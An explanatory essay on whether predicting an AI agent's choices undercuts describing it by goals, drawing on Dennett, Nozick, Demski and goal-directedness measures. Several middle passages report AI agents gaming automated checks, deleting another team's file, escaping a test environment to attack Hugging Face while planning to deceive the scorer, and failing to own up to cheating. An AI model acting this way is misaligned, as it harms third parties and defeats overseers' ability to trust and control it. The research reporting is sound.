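# Does predicting an AI agent's choices undermine treating it as an agent?

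## What is the objection, and what does "predictable" mean?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending messages, without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, often describe these agents as they would describe a person, saying that the system has a goal, considers its options and decides. According to the objection from predictability, these descriptions are inappropriate because if someone can predict a system's choices, the system is a mechanism and not an agent, or at least nobody need treat it as an agent.

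In the broad sense used here, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can explain by goals it pursues. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, equate agency with goal-directedness, which they describe as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities, which a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has a low profile on this scale.

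Neither account requires an agent to be conscious. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, and they leave open whether more general abilities would require it. Moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for its own sake, is a separate question. A system could be an agent in the broad sense and feel nothing, so we can judge the objection without settling whether AI agents are conscious or have moral status.

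### The argument

The objection appears in *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong from 2018 or earlier, which suggests that agency, in many cases, reflects "the observer's inability to explain and predict the agent's actions". The better a video-game player can predict the computer-controlled characters, the less they seem like agents. A user may sense a hostile will in misbehaving software when the programmer can see that it has a bug. Human beings would look like automatons to Omega, the near-perfect predictor in a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem. According to the post, randomness is not enough to create the impression of agency, because someone who knows that a thing behaves randomly already has a prediction about it. The impression arises when the observer cannot make any useful prediction.

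Several readers disagreed in the comments. One had written a simulated robot that hunts virtual food particles. He knew exactly how it worked and could predict that it would find and eat the food, but he still credited it with limited agency. He also suspected that game players seem to "play like a robot" when they are predictably wrong. An expert who foresaw a series of good moves would see understanding in them. These intuitions won't persuade everyone, but they separate an observer's impression of agency from agency itself. The post's author resisted that separation and held that agency is relative to the observer. On that view, the same AI system is an agent to its user and a mechanism to its developer, so only the developer has a reason to stop talking about its goals.

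An objection to the way a whole field describes its subject has to be stronger than that. In full, it goes like this:

1. An agent chooses among options that are open to it.
2. When a predictor can foresee what a system will do, only one option is open to that system.
3. Predictors can foresee what AI systems will do.
4. So AI systems do not choose, and they are not agents.
5. So alignment research should describe AI systems as mechanisms and drop talk of their goals.

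Some philosophers reply by denying step 1. They ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps them predict it, an approach Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. They can therefore call a system an agent without first determining which options were open to it.

People have been replying to step 2 for much longer, because it is the old theological puzzle of whether people are free if God knows what they will do. The usual answer is that a correct forecast does not make the choice it predicts necessary. If a forecast that Ann will take the train is correct, then she must take the train, but only in the sense that the forecast would otherwise be wrong. It does not follow that she had no other option. A defender of the objection can answer that the causes already in place, which made the forecast reliable, closed Ann's options, rather than the forecast itself. But then the argument depends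 on causation, and prediction is only a sign of it. MacDermott and colleagues reject that version too. They hold that an agent needs options in the sense that its decision could go one way or another, and they represent the decision as a variable with several possible values. They do not require the decision to be free from causal influence or impossible to predict.

Step 3 is a factual claim, so a reply to it must examine how well anyone can predict what AI systems do. Finally, a reader may accept steps 1 to 4 but reject step 5, arguing that talk of goals can be useful even for systems that do not strictly choose.

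### How a language model produces an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a simple formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an agent, other software scans the growing text for commands in a fixed format, runs them and adds the results to the text. An action such as deleting a file is therefore a command in the text that other software has run.

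The temperature controls how much chance affects the program's choice of token. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At zero, it always picks the higher-scoring token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes this method, which is usually called greedy decoding. Above zero, two runs from the same starting text can pick different tokens at some point, and from then on each run is continuing a different text.

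This randomness is artificial because it comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Even so, fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero often does not make every run identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness that designers build into sampling from variation that arises in the computing system. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and when two tokens are nearly tied, those digits can determine which one is chosen. Willison (2025), a software developer, relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab of why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the arithmetic.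 Code that stops batch size from affecting the results already exists.

An agent's surroundings also add variation. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and observed that an agent may fail at a task it has previously completed. They attribute the failures partly to chance during execution, and partly to ambiguous instructions and differences in how the agent approaches the task from run to run.

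In principle, someone can control all of this for a language model. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, are a file. Whoever holds the file can copy it, give the copy the same text and seed on suitably configured hardware, and see the action before the original produces it. They can also rewind to any point and run the model again a thousand times, changing one word each time. Nobody can do this with a person, because an identical twin has lived a different life and someone who faces the same question twice remembers the first time. But the copy must receive exactly what the original receives, including the contents of each web page, and the companies behind the leading commercial models keep the weights secret, so only a few people are in a position to try.

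### Predictable by whom, from what, and in what respect

The word "predictable" hides three separate questions, and the objection is only as strong as the answers that go with it.

Whether an agent is predictable depends partly on who does the predicting and with what resources. A user sees a model's replies, its developer can inspect the weights, and an imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power could calculate anything that follows from the present state of the world. Step 3 is plausible if it means that somebody could foresee an AI system's actions in principle. But the same may be true of humans, depending on whether physics leaves room for chance in the brain, and if it is, the objection also counts against human agency. If step 3 means that actual people can foresee the system's actions, it is often false. An objection to AI agency alone needs a sense of "predictable" between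 these two, and the best candidate relies on how easily AI systems can be copied.

It also matters what the prediction is based on. A predictor may extrapolate from past behaviour, reason from the system's internal workings, or rerun the whole system. Past behaviour is the easiest basis to use, but it can mislead badly when circumstances change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models and counted how many cheated to pass an automated check. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A forecaster who used the first figure to predict the second would have been wrong by a factor of almost three. A full rerun avoids this kind of error, but it shows only what the system does in that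 one case and doesn't provide an explanation that would carry over to the next.

A prediction can also be about a single action, an outcome, or a rate over many runs. An outcome can be predictable even when the actions leading to it are not. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, can be confident of the destination without knowing when the car will change lanes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this distinction by scoring how consistently an agent succeeds or fails separately from how similar its steps are from run to run.

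Safety testers usually publish rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with a cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, formally completing a task while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are estimates from only five runs of each scenario variant, and the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

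Nobody can tell from a cheating rate alone whether a model will cheat on its next run. It is a good bet that GPT-6.2 Astra will not cheat on any one run of this kind, yet if each run carried an independent 0.8% chance, a hundred runs would include at least one cheat about 55% of the time. Rates near the middle, such as the 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, are harder to interpret. A model could reach roughly that average across scenarios by cheating every time in half of them and never in the others, in which case anyone who knew the scenario could predict every run. It could also reach the same average by cheating in about half the runs of every scenario, in which case knowing the scenario would not help.

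### Policies, goals and the reasons for speaking of agents

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A language model's weights and sampling settings together determine its policy. Someone who knew a probabilistic policy completely would know the probability of every action but could still be wrong about the next one.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that a system can be described as trying to raise. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. Suppose green grass is worth 10 to him and the trouble of watering subtracts 2. If the grass needs watering, he gets 8 by watering and 0 by leaving the sprinkler off, so he waters. If someone replaces the lawn with a variety that stays green without watering, he gets 10 by leaving the sprinkler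 off, so he stops. His policy changes even though his utility function stays the same. A neighbour who knew what Mr Jones wanted could have predicted his behaviour on both lawns, and that would not make Mr Jones any less goal-directed.

Whether the second kind of description is useful for an AI system depends on the purpose. The most common purpose is forecasting. A developer who has watched a system in tests wants to know what it will do in a new setting. Security teams have a similar need when they model threats. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while exchanging messages about how to deceive the test's scorer. A defender facing such an attack wants to know what a system pursuing a high score would try next. MacDermott and colleagues add a use in design, since engineers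 who want to build a system that is not an agent need to know what to leave out.

People may also want to deal with the system itself. They can offer it incentives, which makes sense only if its behaviour varies with what it stands to gain or lose. Vaid's results are discouraging about one easy-to-apply incentive, rejecting bad work, because most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". People can also ask a system for its reasons, as they would ask a colleague. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tried a simple form of this by asking models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often presented it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

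## If we ascribe goals in order to predict, can better prediction remove them?

People most often describe an AI system by its goals in order to predict what it will do. If that is their only reason, it seems they must drop the goals when a better method of prediction comes along. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked on this problem for decades, because he held that success in prediction is what justifies ascribing beliefs and desires to people as well as to machines.

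### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, explains three methods of prediction, which he calls stances, with the example of a chess-playing computer. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice, so people mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, such as that nothing will happen when you type because the machine isn't plugged in. Someone who takes the design stance reads the program and predicts that the machine will do what the program specifies. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational player, works out what a good move would be in the position, and predicts that move, without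 needing to know the circuits or the program.

Each stance takes less work than the one before but adds an assumption. The design stance fails if the machine malfunctions, and the intentional stance also fails if the program is bad. The designer of an early chess program could beat it by exploiting flaws he knew about. Dennett observed in 1973 that the designers of self-improving programs could no longer do this and had to outwit them as any stranger would.

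*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a system's behavior using the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Finally, the predictor assumes that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. This often produces a short list of likely actions. In a typical chess position, for example, many moves are legal, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

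Dennett calls a system an intentional system if ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and he thinks there is nothing more to having them than that. A thermostat qualifies in a very small way, but a lectern does not, because ascribing a goal to it adds no predictive power. We could say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there already, and so correctly predict that it will stay put, but we knew that beforehand. This test sensibly excludes lecterns, but it raises the question of whether people would also fail it for an observer who could predict them so well that ascribing goals added nothing.

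### Does a mechanical explanation displace a purposive one?

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a complete mechanical explanation of behaviour rules out any explanation by purposes. He imagined playing catch with a small boy, who misses the ball and runs after it. In this example, a technician can explain and predict every movement of the boy's limbs from the state of his nervous system, "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball", and does so more accurately than anyone who assumes that the boy wants the ball. If such demonstrations became common, Malcolm thought, we would have to regard other people as mechanisms. He also thought that nobody could consistently assert this conclusion, because asserting is an intentional act. At the end of the essay, he admitted that he was not entirely convinced that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other.

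The example is persuasive partly because of the phrase about the ball's whereabouts. Light from the ball affects the boy's nervous system, so if the ball had rolled the other way, his neural states and his path would have been different. The technician can leave the ball out of the calculation only because its effects are already in the data.

According to Strander's *Tropism and Equivocation*, a commentary on Dennett's 1973 essay, Dennett rejects the premise that the mechanistic stance precludes the intentional one. Dennett argues that a predictor can decline to assume a system is rational without assuming it is irrational. For example, one can predict whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6 by multiplying the numbers. If the calculator's designer was no mathematician, it is wiser to check the blueprints, and if someone has just dropped it, to check the parts.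 All three methods may lead to the answer 108. The arithmetic is still correct even if the calculator's parts made it print 108.

Closer study sometimes discredits an explanation in terms of goals. Dennett's example is the digger wasp Sphex. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to inspect, and then comes out and drags it in. This looks like careful housekeeping, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times.

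Here the intentional stance gave a wrong prediction, since a sensible animal that had just inspected the burrow would pull the cricket straight in. The experimenter discovered this by moving the cricket, without a theory of the wasp's nervous system. Conversely, a complete theory of a more flexible animal would not make it less flexible. Dennett accepts that every finite mechanism, including the human brain, must have some blind spot of this kind, and he infers that rationality is a matter of degree. On this reasoning, a developer who suspects that an AI agent only appears to pursue a goal should change the agent's circumstances and check whether its behavior still serves that goal. A perfect forecast of the agent's next action would not settle the question.

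### The Martians

A harder case comes from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Dennett reports in *True Believers*. In it, Martians far more intelligent than us can predict people as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. Like the physicist imagined by the French mathematician Laplace, they calculate the future from the positions and motions of particles. Where we see stockbrokers and bids, they see swarms of particles, and they know days in advance which figures will appear as the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to treat anyone as having a belief or a goal. If people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view, then belief seems to exist only for observers as limited as we are.

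Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But he or someone else could have placed the order with indefinitely many other motions, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see this has failed to see "a real pattern" in the world.

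Dennett adds a prediction contest. A Martian and an Earthling overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after following a huge number of physical interactions, including the braking at a distant crossroads that prevents a collision. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. When Dennett presented this in Oxford, an audience member pointed out that the Martian could have calculated the Earthling's prediction too. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information had produced a true sentence about the car.

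The contest proves less than the stockbroker example does. It illustrates how efficient the intentional stance is for someone with little information, which Nozick's objection already grants. The stockbroker example concerns what would have happened if the stockbroker had dialled differently, and that does not depend on who is watching. A sufficiently powerful Martian could calculate this too, by rerunning the physics with a million different finger motions and finding the same trade each time. He could then predict even the imaginary cases, and would lack only a statement of what the million cases have in common. In all of them somebody is trying to buy 500 shares, whether or not the Martian notices.

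Dennett also argues that the Martians must already have the concepts they seem to do without, because anyone who makes a bet with an Earthling treats both parties as having beliefs and wanting to win. This is plausible, but it shows only that the Martians could describe us in terms of goals, which is not enough to support his argument.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to define a real pattern precisely, using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows of 90, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message could describe the stripes and list any dots that break the rule. If the dots are random, no message can be shorter than the full list. Dennett says a pattern exists in the data if some description is more efficient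 than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". So the Martians' skill at calculation doesn't affect whether the pattern exists.

His best illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid's future with certainty. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider", for example, travels diagonally across the grid. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of such objects could work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells.

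Suppose this vast arrangement is playing chess against itself. We could predict what it does next with certainty by calculating the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. We could also find White's best move and expect the program to play it. This is less reliable, since the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine, but a person can do it in her head. So a system can be perfectly predictable at the level of its cells and still be usefully described in terms of goals. A developer who has a language model's weights and can rerun it at will is in much the same position.

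Dennett's definition makes patterns real, but to show that goals are real, we also have to show that the short description needs to mention them. A lectern's behaviour has a very short description, and the lectern has no goals worth mentioning. A thermostat's behaviour can also be described without goals. "It switches the boiler on below 20 degrees" is as short as "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" and predicts at least as well, so an engineer who drops the goal loses nothing. The Martians are in a different situation from the engineer, although Nozick compares the two. Their physics is more accurate but requires an enormously longer calculation, and it provides no short substitute for "he is trying to buy 500 shares".

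Dennett's answer thus works against a predictor who merely calculates more, but it is weaker against one who has a better theory. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a description of people that would be clearly superior to talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett conceded that this might happen, though he considered it a hunch and offered to discuss the odds. Similarly, if AI researchers found a compact account of a model's workings that predicted its behaviour better than its supposed goals did, they would have a reason to stop mentioning the goals. Merely being able to rerun the model and see what it does would not give them that reason.

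Observers also matter more in Dennett's account than his reply to Nozick suggests. In one example, Brown and Jones ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each makes mistakes and treats them as noise, and each could make money by betting on his predictions. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that both patterns could be real and that no deeper fact would determine which interpretation is correct. The choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how serious errors are and how much effort a prediction takes. Dennett thus concedes a lot to the view that agency depends on the observer, but he does not concede that goals disappear when the observer is clever.

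*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour, and so undermines the usual justification for real patterns. One difficulty is that an intentional description throws most of the data away. For example, nobody can reconstruct a broker's finger motions from the fact that he ordered 500 shares. Dennett accepts this, saying that we often want an inexact copy that preserves what is important to us, but that makes the definition of a real pattern depend on our interests again.

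The computer scientist John McCarthy argues in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that intentional concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every conceivable state of the world. If he is right, a case in which beings predict us particle by particle is outside the range for which people developed the concept of belief.

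### Vingean agency

One kind of agency disappears when the observer becomes clever enough to predict the agent's actions. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls it Vingean agency, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict beings smarter than oneself.

In Demski's example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as he could with the best plan he can think of. He cannot predict her moves, because she may see a better one than any he can find. He can narrow his expectations only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. So he can predict that she will succeed, but not how.

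Bob hardly needs to ascribe beliefs to Alice at this stage. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so his own beliefs are his best guide to hers. If he knows she wants cheese and she turns left, he can conclude there is probably cheese on the left.

As Bob learns more, or gets better at calculating the consequences of what he knows, he begins to see which way Alice will turn and why, and knowing that she wants cheese adds less and less to his predictions. Once he understands her completely, her Vingean agency is gone, although she behaves exactly as before. In intermediate cases, each knows things the other doesn't. Bob then has good reason to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own, since he may know that someone has moved the cheese and that she will look in the old place.

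Ants have very little Vingean agency for Demski, who understands how they find the food in his house. But most of the time he takes a more naive view, in which the ants just find the food and it doesn't matter how. He does this because it requires less thought, so someone who could predict the ants step by step may still have a reason to describe them by their goal.

Demski contrasts this with the theorems that decision theorists use to ascribe utility functions. These theorems start from a complete list of an agent's choices, including choices it will never face, and derive probabilities and preferences that fit them. The theorist knows exactly what the agent would do and still ascribes goals to it. This practice is hard to reconcile with the objection from predictability, which would rule out ascribing goals to an agent whose choices are fully known.

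One reader replied that the disappearance of Vingean agency is no problem, because every abstraction becomes dispensable to someone who can easily compute the level below it. You can use density and Archimedes' principle to predict that a helium balloon will rise. With enough computing power, you could also predict it by adding up the impacts of all the molecules, but that wouldn't make density a faulty concept. Demski answered that his worry was about theory. Expected utility theory, which he considers in many ways the best-developed account of agency, makes no empirical predictions and has no built-in connection to the power to bring about outcomes. He suspected that uncertainty was the missing ingredient, as it would be for someone trying to understand entropy while knowing the position of every atom.

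Another reader pointed to a mathematical definition of agency that takes into account how much computation is needed. Under such a definition, a system can be an agent for an observer with little computing power but not for one with a great deal. This is a more careful version of the idea, from the LessWrong post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, that agency reflects the observer's inability to predict, because it replaces a feeling of mystery with a quantity that one could in principle calculate.

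Vingean agency convincingly explains why people find goals useful, but as a definition of agency it has the odd consequence that Bob can make Alice less of an agent by studying, even though nothing about her changes. She still gets the cheese, and she would still have gone right if the cheese had been on the right. Demski suggests counting something as an agent if it has Vingean agency from some perspective. Alice would then still count as an agent however much Bob studied, because a less informed observer could exist. But this definition seems too broad, because it would also count the ball in a pinball machine as an agent. Someone watching the machine for the first time cannot predict the ball's path but can soon predict that it will end up at the bottom.

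### Kasparov, the pinball and a measure in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had described the same combination of ignorance and confidence in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He is too weak a chess player to predict the moves of either Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. In any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that a game between the two would probably end in a win for Kasparov.

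A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* argues that Kasparov differs from the pinball because of what you need to know to predict the outcome. If you know the odds of the ball going left or right at every point, you can prove that it will reach the bottom, but if you know the odds of each of Kasparov's moves, you still need to know that he is trying to win. That is true of the rough odds an amateur would give. But someone who knew the true probability of every move by each player in every position could calculate the chance of a Kasparov win without thinking about what he wants. The commenter has therefore found a difference in what amateurs know about the two systems. A better way to distinguish them is to interfere, as the experimenter did with the wasp. Kasparov looks for another plan if you block his first one, whereas the ball gets stuck if you block its way down.

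Yudkowsky also proposed a measure of how much a process steers the world, and it makes no reference to surprise. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by preference. Count all the outcomes, count those that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and compare the two numbers. On a logarithmic scale:

optimisation in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number ranked at least as high as the actual one)

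Suppose a delivery robot has 1,024 possible routes and takes the fastest. Only one route is at least that fast, so the result is log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. If it takes the fourth fastest, four routes are at least that fast, and the result is log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits. An engineer who used the program to predict the route would get the same numbers as a customer who had no idea which route the robot would take.

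The measure is independent of the observer only if we choose the point of comparison carefully. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, compares the outcome with a default probability distribution, which can represent what we would expect if we did nothing. If an engineer's default included everything she knew about the robot, the fastest route would have a probability of 1 and the robot would score zero bits. The default therefore has to describe a world in which the robot isn't choosing the route.

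A more serious gap in the measure from *Measuring Optimization Power* is that it takes a ranking of outcomes as given and calculates how far up it the actual outcome lies, so we can't use it to determine whether the ranking is the system's goal or one we supplied. A comment on the paper suggests that playing checkers requires no optimisation power, because a program can now play provably correct checkers as deterministically as water runs downhill. But the program still picks good moves out of a larger number of legal ones, and determinism doesn't change those numbers. The comparison with water is harder to dismiss, because water also scores well if we rank the places in a valley from lowest to highest.

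### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem and three others to argue that a system is an agent only relative to a set of prior choices, called a reference frame. The paper starts from a standard definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it encounters. It argues that someone has to make a choice before applying each part of this definition.

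We can draw the boundary of a man with a stick to include the stick or leave it out. We can also draw a learning program's boundary to include its random number generator or leave it out, and this choice affects how predictable the agent is. If the generator is inside, the agent's actions follow from its inputs and internal state, but if it is outside, the agent settles only the probabilities and something else picks the action. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its action, and a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not, but Abel and colleagues maintain that this depends on which causal variables we include in the model. Whether an agent adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense of giving different outputs for the same input.

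The goal is the most important of the four. Abel and colleagues note that we can describe any system as if it had one. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Similarly, a reward function that gives every outcome the value zero fits anything a system does, because it rates all behaviour as equally good. To rule out such empty goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of whether the goal is useful for prediction. Other researchers have built formal measures of goal-directedness on Dennett's test.

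Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have no formal proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good for a given purpose, and a goal that fits any possible behaviour is a poor explanation in every frame. Even if they are right, their conclusion gives the objection from predictability little support, because none of the four choices concerns how well the observer can predict the system. A Martian and an Earthling who agreed on the boundary, the variables, the test for goals and the standard of adaptation would reach the same verdict. How well each could predict the system would matter only if they adopted Dennett's test and took "useful" to mean useful to themselves.

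### Block's lookup table

Nozick worried that a better predictor could remove beliefs and goals. The philosopher Ned Block had the opposite worry, that judging by behaviour would lead us to ascribe them to things that lack them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for, say, an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length, with a sensible reply to everything the other person might type. The machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. An outsider could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent person with beliefs and desires. Yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that its programmers had done all the thinking.

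A defender of the intentional stance can begin by pointing out how large the table would have to be. Even if the other person had only 100 sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation of 50 turns could go in 100⁵⁰ ways, or 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett argues in *True Believers* that the complexity of a naive design explodes as we want a wider range of behaviour from a system, so a real system this flexible must contain some compact way of producing its behaviour. His test is purely behavioural, but he argues that it "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of anything that passes.

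This is a good reason to trust the test in practice, but Block could fairly reply that Dennett claimed more than a practical rule. Dennett wrote that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a true believer, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim, however large the exception would have to be.

The defender could instead accept that the table has beliefs and question the intuition that it doesn't. *Mechanism and Responsibility*, by Dennett, warns against drawing conclusions from simple examples. We readily call the wasp's behaviour merely mechanical because the explanation is so short. If a scientist handed us twenty volumes of fine print and said they contained the design of a man's control system, "merely" would no longer seem apt. Block's table would be much longer than that, but the procedure for using it is as simple as anything the wasp does, and it is hard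 to see how adding entries could make looking up a response count as thinking.

A more convincing reply is that the programmers' goals explain what the machine prints. They had to work out each entry in the table by asking what would be a sensible thing to say, so the table is something like an advance recording of their choices. Accepting this reply means giving up part of Dennett's original claim, because it makes a system's history and inner workings matter as well as its behaviour.

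A system's inner workings, however, do not depend on who is observing it. If Block's table is not a thinker, that is because it works nothing out, which would be true even if nobody could look up its replies in advance. A chess program that compares possible moves does work something out, even though anyone with a copy can predict it as well as they can predict the table. A language model may have memorised some passages, but it cannot be a table like Block's, because even a trillion weights are far too few to store a separate reply to every conversation it can continue.

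## Can goal-directedness be measured in a perfectly predictable system?

On Dennett's test, a system has goals if ascribing them helps to predict its behavior, but he does not say how much this must help, or compared with what other way of predicting it. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have tried to fill this gap with formulas. These make the objection from predictability easier to check, because we can use them to score a system whose every move we know.

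A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor of three squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be in the left or the right square, and the mouse sees where it is and takes one step. Suppose one mouse always steps towards the cheese and another always steps left. Anyone who knows their habits and can see the cheese will predict both mice every time. If predictability ruled out having a goal, a good measure of goal-directedness would treat the two mice alike.

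### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description is a rule that gives an output, or a probability for each output, after every possible history. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for it, with some rate of error. The observer begins by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

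P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. The averages can weight simpler descriptions more.

A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its supposed goal are about equally simple to state. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, usually searches through possible continuations. Without that search, its policy network just turns a board position into a move, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But a full description of how the network does this is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes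 a few words.

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device descriptions covered every rule that determines the next move from the last move and the contents of the square ahead. There are more than 10¹⁴ such rules, even excluding rules with random errors. The agent descriptions covered only four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gave to each whole path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

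| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

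The circles and the straight path to the balloon are both easy to predict, yet the method classifies the circles as the work of a device and the straight path as the work of an agent, both with great confidence. The odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1 for the straight path. Only the random path is impossible to predict. Both descriptions did slightly worse on it than giving every move a probability of one in four, which would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, and the verdict was much weaker. The method can tell an agent from a device only if at least one of the descriptions can predict the behaviour.

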